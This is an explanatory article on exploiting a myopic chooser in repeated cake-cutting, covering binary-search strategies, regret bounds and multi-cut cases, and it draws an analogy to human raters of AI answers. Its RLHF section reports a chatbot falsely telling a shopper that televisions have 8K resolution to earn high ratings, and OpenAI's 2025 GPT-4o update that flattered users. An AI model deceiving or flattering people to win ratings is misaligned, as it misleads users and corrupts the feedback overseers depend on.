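# Exploiting a myopic chooser in repeated cake-cutting and in human rating of AI

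## What is repeated cut-and-choose, and how does it resemble rating an AI's answers?

Cut-and-choose is a procedure for dividing something between two people. One cuts it into two pieces, the other takes whichever piece he prefers, and the cutter keeps what is left. Delgosha and Gohari (2012), in *Information Theoretic Cutting of a Cake*, find the procedure in the Hebrew Bible, where Abram and Lot divide the land. It protects both people fairly well when they use it once. It has a weakness when they use it every day on the same kind of cake, because each choice gives the cutter a clue to what the chooser likes, and she can place her next cut accordingly. Rating an AI's answers also involves a long series of choices between two options, as developers repeatedly ask people which of two answers is better and train the system on their replies.

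### A single cake

"Cake" stands for any divisible resource whose parts differ, such as land or computing time. Mathematicians represent it as the interval from 0 to 1. Each player has a value density, a curve whose height shows how much that player values the cake at each point. The value of a piece is the area under the curve over that piece, so two separate pieces together are worth the sum of their values. The whole cake is worth 1 to each player. Brânzei, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2024), in *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting*, also require every density to stay between two fixed positive bounds. Every stretch of cake is therefore worth something to every player, and each player has exactly one midpoint, the cut that makes two pieces of equal value to that player.

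In this example, Alice cuts the cake and Bob chooses a piece. Alice values the cake uniformly, with a density of 1, so any piece is worth its length to her and her midpoint is 1/2. Bob prefers the right side. His density is 0.5 on the left half and 1.5 on the right half, so the left half is worth 0.25 to him and the right half 0.75. Starting from the left end, he needs the whole left half plus another sixth of the cake, worth 0.25, to reach a value of 0.5. His midpoint is therefore 2/3.

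If Bob simply takes the piece he likes better, the two of them fare as follows.

| Alice cuts at | Left piece, to Bob | Right piece, to Bob | Bob takes | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | right | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | right | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | right (a tie) | 0.667 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 | left | 0.30 | 0.55 |

If Alice knows nothing about Bob, she should cut at her own midpoint, because then she gets 0.50 whatever he does. A cut at 2/3 would give her more against this Bob, but against a Bob who favours the left, it would leave her with the right-hand piece, which she values at one third. This reasoning follows the usual assumption, stated in *Non-Exploitable Protocols for Repeated Cake Cutting* (Tamuz, Vardi and Ziani, 2018), that each player is cautious and maximises the least he or she can end up with. A cutter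 who has some idea of the chooser's likely tastes may prefer to gamble. In one of Delgosha and Gohari's examples, the cake is half cream and half chocolate, each player cares for only one of the two, and their tastes probably differ. Alice does best on average by putting all the cream on one side and all the chocolate on the other, though she gets nothing if they both like the same thing.

The cautious cut favours the chooser, since Alice gets exactly half by her own measure and Bob gets 0.75 by his. Brânzei and Phillips (2026) explain in *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert* that a cutter who knows the chooser's values can gain the advantage by making one piece just good enough for him to take and keeping everything else. Here, Alice would cut at 2/3 and get 0.667. This is her Stackelberg value, the most she could get per round if she knew Bob's preferences and he took his favourite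 piece, with ties broken in her favour. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed the advantage of the firm that moves first in a market. The tie-breaking matters very little, because if Alice cuts at 0.66 instead, Bob strictly prefers the right piece, 0.51 to 0.49, and she still gets 0.66.

Two features of the table will matter once the game repeats. First, Bob loses more (0.25) than Alice gains (0.167) when she moves the cut from 1/2 to 2/3. Second, cutting slightly short of Bob's midpoint barely lowers Alice's payoff, but cutting slightly past it makes him switch sides, and her payoff drops from about two thirds to about one third.

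### The same cake every day

The repeated game lasts T rounds, where T is called the horizon, and each round uses a new, identical cake. Alice cuts the cake at one point, Bob sees the cut and takes the left or right piece, and Alice gets the other. Each player's density is private and never changes. Alice observes only which side Bob took, so she has to infer how much he liked it, or how close the decision was, from where she cut.

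Bob benefits from seeing the cut before he chooses. Brânzei and colleagues call this version sequential and contrast it with a simultaneous one, in which Bob names a side before he sees the cut. If Bob predictably says "right" in the simultaneous game, Alice can cut at 1 and leave him nothing, so he has to be unpredictable to be safe. When he sees the cut first, he can always secure at least 0.50, because at least one of the two pieces is worth that much to him.

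A myopic chooser always takes the piece he prefers now and ignores how Alice will use his choice later. Tamuz and colleagues add that when he is indifferent he chooses consistently, so the same cut always gets the same response. In their illustration, the chooser meets a different cutter each day, and the second cutter has seen what he took on the first day. If she values the piece he left at more than half, she can repeat the cut, knowing he will repeat his choice, and get more than half at no risk. Alice in our example values the cake uniformly, so repeating a cut at 1/2 gets her only 0.50. But if Bob takes the right piece, she learns that his midpoint is beyond 1/2. To gain, she must move the cut to the right without knowing how far is safe. She can do this by binary search, halving the range in which his midpoint could lie with each cut.

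To measure how well each player does over a whole game, Brânzei and colleagues use two running totals. Alice's Stackelberg regret is her total shortfall from her Stackelberg value. If S is that value and u₁, u₂ and so on are her payoffs in successive rounds, it is

(S − u₁) + (S − u₂) + (S − u₃) + …, with one term for each of the T rounds.

If Alice plays safe and cuts at 1/2 in every round, she falls one sixth short of the Stackelberg value S each time, so her regret after 600 rounds is 100. Her regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, so she never closes the gap. If it grew more slowly than T, her average payoff would approach S. Her regret in a single round can be negative if Bob takes the piece he likes less and leaves her with more than S.

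The chooser's regret is the total value Bob gives up by taking the piece he likes less. If Alice cuts at 0.60 and Bob takes the left piece, worth 0.40 to him, instead of the right piece, worth 0.60, that round adds 0.20 to his regret. If his regret over T rounds grows no faster than T to the power α, then α is his regret exponent. When α is 0, his regret stays below some fixed amount however long the game lasts. An exponent of 1/2 allows regret on the order of 100 in a game of 10,000 rounds.

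A myopic Bob has exactly zero regret whether he gets 0.75 a round or 0.50, because regret takes Alice's cuts as given and measures only whether he picked the better of the two pieces in front of him. It leaves out the more generous cuts she might have kept offering if his choices had taught her less. So a Bob with zero regret may lose the most over the long run.

### From a cherry to several cuts

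The first version of the problem is in Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1995). According to Sylvain Sorin's review, the book grew out of reports to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968. The book is about games that two players repeat while at least one of them is unsure which game they are in. The better-informed player wants to profit from what he knows, but his moves reveal it. In the book's simplest setting, he can keep his information secret only by not using it, which in cake-cutting means that Bob can hide his taste only by choosing as though he did not have it.

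Aumann and Maschler's cake is plain except for a single cherry. Alice does not care about the cherry. Bob either likes it or does not, and Alice starts with a probability for each. She may cut in only two places, and the players move at the same time. Alice therefore has little to learn about Bob and few ways to use what she learns. According to Brânzei and colleagues, Aumann and Maschler worked out which payoffs Bob can steer towards over many rounds.

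Delgosha and Gohari also gave Alice two options, though in their game Bob sees her move. She can make a safe cut, which is always worth exactly half to each player, or a risky one, where each player prefers one side. The players' values are drawn from a known probability distribution and then stay fixed. Delgosha and Gohari found an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone, in which Bob takes his favourite piece every time. Alice keeps making the risky cut as long as she has had at least as many good rounds as bad ones. The result holds when the risky cut is already a good bet for her in a single round. Bob's myopia seems defensible here because he has nothing to gain from disguising his preferences, but that is largely because Alice has only one risky cut available. She can't move the cut gradually towards Bob's midpoint, which is how she would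 take his surplus.

Tamuz and colleagues removed both the probabilities and the short menu. They called a procedure exploitable if the cutter can arrange to be sure, on some day, which piece a myopic chooser will take. Plain cut-and-choose is exploitable on the second day, so they redesigned the rules. Brânzei and colleagues kept the plain rules and let the players have any densities within the bounds. They asked how much Alice can gain from a Bob who is myopic or nearly so, and how either player can hold the other to about half. In February 2026, Brânzei and Phillips gave Alice more than one cut per cake. If she loves the two ends and Bob loves the middle, two cuts let her give him the middle and keep both ends, which no single cut can do. She can therefore gain more, but she has to learn more about his preferences first.

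### A person with two answers to compare

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI to produce answers that people prefer. Developers commonly learn these preferences by showing a person two answers and asking which is better. This rater is in much the same position as Bob in the sequential game. He sees both options before choosing, applies standards the system does not know in advance, and gives a single pairwise judgement before moving on to the next pair. The developer records his choices and uses them to shape later answers, as Alice uses Bob's choices to place later cuts. A conscientious rater is almost necessarily myopic, because he is asked only which answer is better. The two situations are less alike in their payoffs than in their flow of information. Alice eats the piece Bob leaves, but no one receives the rejected answer as a payoff, so whether an AI system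 has anything to gain at the rater's expense depends on what its developer trains it to pursue.

People call such raters short-sighted, a word that covers two separate failings. Bob's failing is that he ignores how his choice will be used. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) studies the same failing in a repeated game between a person and an online platform. Its "naive" user responds to each offer as if unaware that the platform will learn from the response. Its "strategic" user considers what the platform will do next, so he might not click on a Facebook post that interests him because a click would bring many similar posts. Both users know how much they like the post. A laboratory experiment cited in the paper found that over half of users consciously strategise on online platforms, so naivety is not the general rule.

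The other failing is to judge before the outcome is known. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated shopper who wants a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three on offer has. A chatbot trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation tells the shopper that two of them do. A shopper who believes this may rate the advice highly, buy one of the two, and discover only at home that it lacks 8K. His rating depends on what he expects from the purchase, and the chatbot can raise that expectation without making the purchase any better. Liang and colleagues propose showing the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for the rating.

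Bob never has this second problem, because he knows what each piece is worth to him when he takes it. Alice still exploits him. A shopper who waits a month before rating the advice avoids judging too early, but he is still myopic in Bob's sense if he reports his true opinion without considering how it will be used. Waiting makes his ratings more useful to anyone who wants to learn his tastes and profit from them. Conversely, a rater who considers how every judgement will affect training still cannot tell whether the television has 8K just from what the chatbot says.

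Public discussion tends to confuse judging before the outcome with choosing myopically. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses. Within days it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and that the small group who tried the new model before release seemed to like it. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much reliance on "short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help when people judge an answer before they see its outcome, but it would not help a myopic chooser, because long-term satisfaction is another preference for the system to learn.

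## How does a cutter find a myopic chooser's preferences, and what does she gain?

Alice needs to learn only one number about a myopic Bob, his midpoint. As the cut moves from 0 to 1, he switches exactly once, from choosing the right-hand piece to choosing the left-hand one, and Brânzei and Phillips compare Alice's task to finding a threshold on a line. It resembles guessing a number from the answers "higher" and "lower", except that each guess also divides a cake, so a bad guess leaves her with a worse piece than she could have had.

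### Search, then commit

In Brânzei and colleagues' plan, Alice first searches for Bob's midpoint, then makes the same cut in every remaining round.

1. Alice starts with an interval that must contain Bob's midpoint, namely the whole cake from 0 to 1.
2. She cuts at the point that splits the interval into two parts of equal value to her.
3. If Bob takes the right piece, his midpoint lies at the cut or beyond it, so she keeps the right part of the interval. If he takes the left piece, she keeps the left part.
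4. She repeats steps 2 and 3 until the interval is worth no more than 1/T to her. If she values the cake uniformly, it is then at most 1/T wide.
5. In every remaining round she cuts just outside the interval, on the side nearer her own midpoint. Bob takes the piece that contains the interval, and she keeps the other, which is the larger one by her measure.

In step 2, Alice cuts the interval into two parts that she values equally, whatever its length. Her first cut is therefore at her own midpoint, where she would also cut if she were playing safe, so she loses nothing by making it. She learns from Bob's choice which piece she should aim to keep.

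Alice cuts outside the interval in step 5 because its end might be exactly Bob's midpoint. If she cut there, he would be indifferent and might take the piece she wants. Moving the cut a further 1/T away makes him strictly prefer the other piece. If he settles ties consistently, as Tamuz and colleagues assume, she doesn't need this margin. The end of the interval nearer her midpoint is always a cut she has already tried, so repeating it will get the same answer.

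Alice never finds out how Bob's tastes vary along the cake. Infinitely many densities have a midpoint of 2/3, and myopic choosers with any of them would make the same choices, except in ties. She doesn't need to tell them apart, because the only thing about Bob that affects her Stackelberg value is his midpoint. That value is one half plus her value for the cake between her midpoint and his.

### The example over 100 rounds

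In the earlier example, Alice values the cake uniformly and Bob's midpoint is 2/3. Suppose they play 100 rounds, and Alice uses the first five to search for Bob's midpoint, then repeats her fifth cut in the remaining 95.

| Round | Alice cuts at | Bob takes | Interval Alice keeps | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | right | 0.5 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.75 | left | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.250 | 0.625 |
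| 3 | 0.625 | right | 0.625 to 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.563 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | left | 0.625 to 0.6875 | 0.313 | 0.531 |
| 5 | 0.65625 | right | 0.65625 to 0.6875 | 0.656 | 0.516 |
| 6 to 100, each | 0.65625 | right | unchanged | 0.656 | 0.516 |
| Total over 100 rounds | | | | 64.7 | 52.0 |
| Total if she always cuts at 1/2 | | | | 50.0 | 75.0 |

Alice loses a little during the search. She gets 2.34 from the first five cakes, compared with 2.50 if she had cut every one at 1/2. The loss comes from rounds 2 and 4, when she cuts past Bob's midpoint and he takes the side she wants. Round 6 makes up the difference exactly, bringing both totals to 3.00. From round 7 onwards she is ahead, and her lead grows by 0.156 with each cake.

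Bob's payoff falls with each cut of the search. In round 1 he gets 0.25 more than half, and in this example each further cut halves that excess, until it is less than 0.02.

Each answer gives Alice one bit of information, and the later bits are worth less to her than the early ones. Delgosha and Gohari studied how much a cutter gains from each bit she learns about the chooser, in a model where she spies on him before cutting, whereas here she learns from his choices. After three answers she can count on 0.625 a round, and after five on 0.656. Two more search cuts, at about 0.672 and 0.664, would bring the interval below the 1/T width in step 4. If she then stayed at 0.664, she would finish with 65.1 and Bob with 50.9. If she searched for nine rounds before settling, her total would fall to 64.9, because the eighth cut overshoots and the slightly better final position does not make up for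 the loss over the remaining rounds.

### Why the regret grows so slowly

Alice would collect 66.7 over the 100 rounds at her Stackelberg value of 2/3 a round. Her regret with the five-cut search is therefore about 2.0. Half comes from the search and half from the 95 rounds in which she cuts slightly short of his midpoint. Brânzei and colleagues bound these two parts separately for any pair of players.

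Let n be the number of search rounds. The whole cake is worth 1, so a search round can put Alice at most 1 behind her Stackelberg value, and the search can cost her at most n. Each answer halves the value of the interval, so after n answers it is worth 2⁻ⁿ to her. When she commits, she loses at most the value of the interval plus the value of the safety margin. The margin is 1/T wide and therefore worth at most Δ/T, where Δ is the upper bound on her density. Her total regret is at most

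n + (T − n) × (2⁻ⁿ + Δ/T).

If she searches for n = log₂ T rounds, rounded up, then 2⁻ⁿ is at most 1/T. The second part of the sum then stays below 1 + Δ however long the game lasts, while the search part grows by one round each time T doubles. The total is at most log₂ T + 2 + Δ, which is O(log T). This is Proposition 1 of the paper.

In a game of a million rounds, the uniform Alice would search for 20 rounds, and her regret would be at most 22. If she always cut at 1/2 against the same Bob, her regret would be about 167,000. Her actual regret is usually well below the bound, which counts a whole cake as lost in every search round. For the five-cut search above, the formula gives a bound of 8.9.

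The proof needs one small repair. Brânzei and colleagues have Alice search for a number of rounds equal to the natural logarithm of T, which is about 0.69 times log₂ T. The interval is then still worth about T to the power −0.69, so the bound on her losses over T rounds grows like T to the power 0.31, which eventually exceeds any multiple of log T. If she searches for log₂ T rounds instead, the proposition holds as stated.

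### What Bob loses

Bob still gets at least half by his own measure in every round. By choosing which two pieces he sees, Alice takes away only what he could have had above half. His best option is worth 0.75 in the first round and 0.516 in the sixth.

In *Better Ways to Cut a Cake*, Brams, Jones and Klamler (2007) define the surplus as the part of the cake that remains after each player has received a piece worth 50% to them. In the example, the surplus lies between the two players' midpoints, 1/2 and 2/3, and is worth 0.167 to Alice and 0.25 to Bob. A cut at 1/2 gives all of it to Bob, while a cut at 0.65625 gives nearly all of it to Alice.

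Two common tests of fairness do not distinguish between these cuts. An allocation is envy-free if neither player would rather have the other's piece, and efficient if no other allocation helps one player without hurting the other. Brams and colleagues show that every cut from one midpoint to the other is envy-free, and note that it is also efficient among divisions made with a single straight cut. Brânzei and colleagues object that the exploitative outcome is not equitable, because the players do not value their own shares equally. Alice's share is worth 0.656 to her, while Bob's is worth only 0.516 to him.

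By that test, though, the cautious cut is worse, since it gives Alice 0.50 and Bob 0.75. Alice's search reverses the chooser's usual advantage. Brânzei and Phillips observe that she would get exactly her Stackelberg value if the players swapped roles for a single cake. A cautious Bob would cut at his own midpoint, 2/3, and Alice would take the left piece. Searching gets her almost as much while she is still the cutter. How badly she treats Bob therefore depends on whether he was entitled to the chooser's advantage. He has a stronger complaint if he agreed to the procedure expecting to keep that advantage every day.

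The players' combined payoff also falls in this example, from 1.25 a round to about 1.17 if the whole cake counts as 1 for each, because the surplus passes from Bob to Alice, who values it less. The combined payoff can rise with other preferences. In an example from Brams and colleagues, half the cake is vanilla and half is chocolate. The cutter values the vanilla half twice as much as the chocolate half, and the chooser values them equally. A cautious cut at 3/8 gives the cutter 0.50 and the chooser 0.625. If the cutter knew the chooser's midpoint and cut there, at 1/2, she would get 0.667 and he would get 0.50. The combined payoff would rise from 1.125 to about 1.167, but the chooser would still lose his whole surplus.

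### The assumptions behind the proof

Alice permanently discards part of the interval after every answer, which is safe only if Bob's preferences stay fixed. Suppose his midpoint moves from 2/3 to 0.6 after round 5. At her cut of 0.65625 he now prefers the left piece, and Alice gets 0.344 a round, less than if she had never searched. She would soon notice that he was taking the other side, but the plan has no step for restarting the search.

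Bob must also answer truthfully and without error. If he takes the left piece by mistake in round 1, Alice rules out the half of the cake that contains his midpoint. All her later search cuts then fall to the left of 1/2, and she ends up cutting close to 1/2 for the rest of the game and gaining almost none of the surplus. Bob can mislead her in the same way by taking the worse piece on purpose. He must also see the cut before he answers, because otherwise she can't infer from his answer which side of the cut his midpoint is on.

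The search works with one cut per cake, because a single threshold then separates the "right" answers from the "left" ones. With several cuts per cake, there is no single threshold to find.

The densities must stay within fixed bounds. The upper bound on Alice's density limits how much value she gives up for her safety margin. The lower bound on Bob's density ensures that he is indifferent at only one cut. Without it, he could reach half his value at 0.6 and place no value on the cake between 0.6 and 0.7, so every cut in that stretch would be a tie. If he always broke ties by taking the left piece, an Alice with uniform density couldn't get more than 0.6 a round, although her Stackelberg value is 0.7 because its definition breaks ties in her favour. She would fall at least 0.1 short in every round, so her regret would grow in proportion to T.

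The proof also assumes that Alice has her own interests and controls every cut. Delgosha and Gohari liken the cutter to a seller who sets a price, with the buyer choosing between the item and his money. A generous cutter could run the same search and then choose how much of the surplus to leave Bob. Once Alice knows that his midpoint is close to 2/3, she can cut almost anywhere between 1/2 and that point, confident that he will take the right-hand piece. A cut at 0.60 would give each of them a piece they value at 0.60. She could not identify this even split from his choices alone, because they reveal only his midpoint, not how he values the cake on either side of it.

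Finally, the game must last long enough for Alice to recover what she loses while searching, and she must know roughly how long it will last to judge when to stop searching. Against Bob in the example, she is ahead of a cautious cutter after seven rounds. If his midpoint were 0.51, very close to her own, the surplus would be tiny and her early cuts would repeatedly overshoot. A seven-cut search would leave her 0.48 behind the cautious cutter, and she would need another 61 rounds to catch up.

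## Does the search still work when preferences are complicated?

With one cut per cake, Alice needs to know only Bob's midpoint. In Brânzei and Phillips's game, she makes several cuts and groups the pieces into two bundles. Bob takes the bundle he prefers, so the details of his preferences matter too. Her search still works against a myopic Bob, but it takes much longer.

### What extra cuts are worth

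Neighbouring pieces always go into different bundles, because a cut between two pieces in the same bundle would have no effect. With two cuts, Bob therefore chooses between the middle piece and the two end pieces together.

Suppose Alice still values the cake uniformly but plays a new Bob, who prefers the middle. His density is 4/3 between 1/4 and 3/4, and 2/3 in the outer quarters. His midpoint is 1/2, the same as Alice's, so with a single cut she can't get more than 1/2. If she instead makes two cuts, at 5/16 and 11/16, the middle piece is 3/8 of the cake and worth exactly half to Bob. She offers him that piece and keeps the two ends, which total 5/8. No other division does better, because Bob needs at least 3/8 of the cake to reach half. Her Stackelberg value with two cuts is therefore 5/8, as in Brânzei and Phillips's illustration.

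Extra cuts don't always help. The earlier Bob, who prefers the right side, has a density of 1.5 throughout the right half, so he needs a third of the cake from there. A single cut at 2/3 gives him exactly that and leaves Alice 2/3, the most she can get with any number of cuts. Extra cuts help her when the parts that Bob values most, relative to her, are not all at one end.

### Two cuts: a pair of moving knives

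Alice's two-cut strategy comes from Austin's procedure, in which two knives move across the cake. The left knife slides from 0 to Bob's midpoint, while Bob moves the right knife so that the cake between the knives is always worth exactly half to him. Every two-cut division that leaves him indifferent appears at some moment, and Alice notes which one contains the bundle she values most. For the Bob who likes the middle, the knives move as follows.

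| Left knife | Right knife | Length of centre | Alice's value for the ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.125 | 0.5625 | 0.4375 | 0.5625 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the repeated game, Bob only chooses bundles and never cuts the cake, so Alice has to infer from his choices where he would have cut it.

1. She places the left cut at 0, then at η, 2η, 3η and so on, where η is a small spacing.
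2. At each position she finds the right cut by binary search. The centre grows as the right cut moves right, so Bob switches from the ends to the centre exactly once.
3. She stops when the left cut passes Bob's midpoint. Everything to the right of it is then worth less than half to him, and no right cut can make him indifferent.
4. She picks the pair of cuts that gives her the best bundle, then enlarges the other bundle slightly as a safety margin.
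5. She repeats those two cuts in every remaining round.

A finer spacing means more searching but a better final division. Alice runs about 1/η searches, each taking about log(1/η) rounds. The best pair of cuts may lie between two positions she tried, so in each later round she falls short of her Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to η. Leaving out constants, her regret is at most

(1/η) × log(1/η) + T × η.

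The two terms are about equal when η is near √(log T / T), and her regret is then of order √(T log T).

In a game of a million rounds against the Bob who likes the middle, Alice would try about 100 positions and spend up to ten rounds on each. After about 1,000 rounds, she would get at least 0.61 from every cake. Her total would exceed 600,000, compared with 500,000 if she always played safe. The search is far slower than with one cut, but it takes only a thousandth of the game.

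### Three or more cuts: mapping Bob's tastes

Trying every combination of positions would take far too long with many cuts, so Brânzei and Phillips have Alice map Bob's whole density by comparing short strips of cake.

She first finds his midpoint, 1/2 in the example, and takes a strip just to its left as a reference, say from 0.4 to 0.5. She then offers a bundle of everything from 0 to 0.4 plus a new strip from 0.5 to some point z. Bob values everything left of his midpoint at exactly half the cake's value, and this bundle replaces the reference strip with the new one. He therefore takes it only if he values the new strip more than the reference strip. A binary search over z finds the point where he values the two strips equally, which is 0.6 here.

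Alice then measures a strip starting at 0.6 the same way, and it ends at 0.7. The next strip is wider, running from 0.7 to 0.85, because it extends into the outer quarter, where Bob needs more cake to get the same value. She maps the left side similarly. Each comparison needs three cuts, so she can't use this method in the two-cut game. She compares every strip with the reference strip or with an adjacent one, which keeps small errors from building up along the cake.

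Once the map is complete, she can calculate the best k cuts without asking Bob anything more. If she uses strips of width about 1/√(Tk), her regret is at most of order √(Tk) × log(Tk). Brânzei and Phillips leave open whether two cuts and three cuts need different methods.

### The hidden spike

A cleverer search would not bring the regret back down to log T. Brânzei and Phillips prove this by constructing a Bob whose preferences have one small peculiarity that Alice can't find without incurring a lot of regret.

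In the two-cut version, Bob likes both ends of the cake. Each end is 2/9 of the cake, and his density is 3/2 there and 3/5 in the middle. Alice's best plan is to give him most of both ends and keep the rest, which is worth 2/3 to her. Suppose the left end contains a narrow spike, where Bob's density is 2 in the left half and 1 in the right half. If Alice places her left cut exactly at the centre of the spike, he gets the richer half and she keeps the poorer one. She can then satisfy him with slightly less cake, and her Stackelberg value rises in proportion to the spike's width.

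The average density in the spike is still 3/2, so a bundle that contains all or none of it is worth the same to Bob as it would be without the spike. Alice can therefore detect the spike only by cutting inside it, and even then Bob's choice reveals it only if the two bundles are otherwise almost equal to him. If she tests a place where there is no spike, he takes the bundle she was hoping to keep, and she gets at most 7/12 instead of 2/3, so she loses at least 1/12 with every failed test.

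Suppose the spike's width is proportional to 1/√T. It could then be in about √T places, and each division tests at most two of them. If Alice checks them all, she loses on the order of √T from failed tests. If she gives up, she loses on the order of 1/√T in each of T rounds, which also adds up to order √T.

The same argument shows that with k cuts, any deterministic strategy for Alice has regret of at least order √T / k^(3/2) against some myopic Bob. When k is fixed, Alice can achieve this regret up to logarithmic factors.

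### Asking for numbers instead of choices

Bob's answers in the game are very brief, but fuller answers would not help much to reveal the spike. In the Robertson-Webb model, the standard way to measure the work in a cake-cutting procedure, a mediator can ask a player two kinds of question: where they would cut so that the left part has a given value, and how much they value the part to the left of an existing cut.

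Brânzei and Phillips count the questions a mediator needs to find a division within ε of Alice's Stackelberg value. With k cuts, where k is at least two, the number lies between order 1/ε and order k/ε, even if the mediator may choose questions at random. To stay within the upper limit, the mediator divides the cake into k/ε slices of equal value to Alice, asks Bob what each is worth to him, and computes the best division that cuts only between slices. Moving a cut to the edge of a slice reduces Alice's value by at most ε/k, so moving all k cuts reduces it by at most ε. With two cuts and an error of 0.01, this takes 200 slices and 400 questions. The lower limit comes from cases with a spike in a random place, where each question about Bob's values rules out only a stretch about as wide as the spike.

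A fair division can take far fewer questions to find. In *The Query Complexity of Cake Cutting*, Brânzei and Nisan (2017) studied perfect division, in which both players value both bundles at half. They showed that for two players and two cuts, about log(1/ε) questions are enough, using an approximation of the same moving knives. When the left knife reaches Bob's midpoint, the centre consists of the cake that was outside it at the start. If Alice valued the centre at less than half at the start, she values it at more than half at the end, so a binary search can find the position in between where she values it at half. She can't search for her best position this way, because she can't tell from a poor position whether to look further left or right.

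### When Alice may divide the cake in any way

Suppose Alice may make any number of cuts and put any collection of fragments into a bundle. Brânzei and Phillips prove that for any deterministic strategy she uses, there is some myopic Bob against whom her regret is at least of order T/(log T)².

A weaker version is easy to prove. If the game will last T rounds, most of Bob's value can be spread over 2^T tiny stretches of the cake, and Alice will never learn enough about them. But this proof uses a different Bob for each game length, with more complicated tastes in longer games. Brânzei and Phillips construct a single Bob, with fixed tastes, who causes this much regret in every sufficiently long game.

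In one example, the left half of the cake consists of an endless series of shrinking intervals. Bob's value density is 2 in one half of each interval and 2/3 in the other, and Alice does not know which half he favours. His density is also 2/3 throughout the right half of the cake. The favoured halves add up to a quarter of the cake but are worth half of it to Bob, so if Alice knew them all, she could give him only those and keep 3/4 of the cake.

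Bob makes one of two choices each round, so over T rounds Alice's strategy can lead to at most about 2^T different divisions. Bob can favour either half of each interval, so a block of 5T intervals has 2^(5T) possible patterns of favoured halves. With far more patterns than divisions, there is at least one pattern for which every division she could reach is wrong in about a tenth of the intervals or more. The intervals shrink slowly enough that these mistakes add at least order 1/(log T)² to her regret in every round. Even if she knew Bob's favourite half in each of the first million intervals, the remaining intervals would cover about 6% of the cake. One bit per round is too little information for her to learn preferences this detailed. It is not known whether her total regret must grow in proportion to T.

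### The regimes compared

The table compares these results with the one-cut search of Brânzei and colleagues. It ignores constants and uses natural logarithms, so the figures for a million rounds give only a rough scale. The last column shows how many times larger each expression becomes when the game lengthens from a million to 100 million rounds. This ratio does not depend on the constants.

| Alice's options | Regret | At T = 1,000,000 | Growth over 100 times as many rounds |
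|---|---|---|---|
| One cut | at most log T | 14 | 1.3 times |
| Two cuts | at least √T / 2^(3/2) | 350 | 10 times |
| Two cuts | at most √(T log T) | 3,700 | 12 times |
| Three cuts | at most √(3T) × log(3T) | 26,000 | 13 times |
| Any division | at least T/(log T)² | 5,200 | 56 times |
| Safe play against the Bob who likes the middle | T/8 | 125,000 | 100 times |

The lower bounds depend heavily on their constants. With those in Brânzei and Phillips's proofs, the guaranteed minimum over a million rounds is only about 13 for two cuts and 39 for arbitrary divisions. These bounds limit how quickly Alice can approach her Stackelberg value, but they give Bob little protection, because if arbitrary divisions are too hard to learn, she can use only one or two cuts and still take much of the surplus.

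### Few unknowns, and answers that point the way

Fast exploitation needs preferences that a few parameters can describe. The same pattern appears in other problems of learning from choices. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) studies how many comparisons it takes to rank n objects. In general, it takes at least order n log n. When the objects are points in d-dimensional space, ranked by distance from a common reference point, order d log n comparisons are enough if the learner chooses which pairs to compare. For 1,000 objects in five dimensions, this is about fifty comparisons instead of thousands, ignoring constants. A learner that compares pairs at random needs almost all of the 499,500 possible pairs.

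Pricing is a closer parallel, since a buyer reveals only whether an offer is acceptable. *Optimal Contextual Pricing and Extensions* (2020) covers goods with d features, where the buyer's valuation is a weighted sum of those features. It shows that the seller's regret over T rounds is at most of order d log log T + d log d, so regret hardly grows as the game gets longer.

In *Nonparametric Contextual Online Bilateral Trade*, Coccia, Bernasconi and Celli (2026) do not assume that preferences are a weighted sum of features. A mediator proposes a price to a buyer and a seller and learns only whether they trade. Their valuations can depend on the d features in any way that does not change too abruptly. The regret over T rounds is then of order T^((d−1)/d), apart from logarithms. With ten features and a million rounds, that is about 250,000. The mediator wants trades to happen and is not exploiting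 anyone, but faces a similar learning problem. They also prove that regret must grow at this rate even if the mediator sees both valuations after every round, so the difficulty comes from how complicated the preferences can be and not just from the one-bit answers.

Having few parameters is not enough by itself to make the search work, however. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) describes games in which a leader commits to a strategy and sees only the follower's action. The numbers of actions and possible follower types are small and fixed. Yet if it takes L bits to write down the follower's payoffs, the leader's regret can reach order 2^(2L), which is 2^64 for 32-bit numbers. The leader profits only by choosing a strategy inside one tiny region, and every strategy outside it produces the same response.

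Bob's spike is hard to find for the same reason. Even if Alice knows everything about him except the spike's position, she loses on the order of √T finding it. His midpoint is also a single number, but she can find it in about log T rounds because each answer shows her which way to move the cut. A failed test for the spike rules out only the places she has just cut.

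## How far can a chooser protect himself by sometimes taking the worse piece?

Alice's binary search can't recover from a false answer. In the 100-round example, Alice makes her third cut at 0.625, and Bob prefers the right piece. Suppose he takes the left piece instead and gets 0.125 less that round. Alice wrongly concludes that his midpoint is between 0.5 and 0.625, and she settles at 0.594 instead of 0.656. Bob's total over the 100 rounds rises from 52.0 to 61.0, while hers falls from 64.7 to 58.7.

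Alice can guard against false answers by making the same cut several times. How many repeats she needs depends on whether Bob is careless or lying.

### Mistakes and lies

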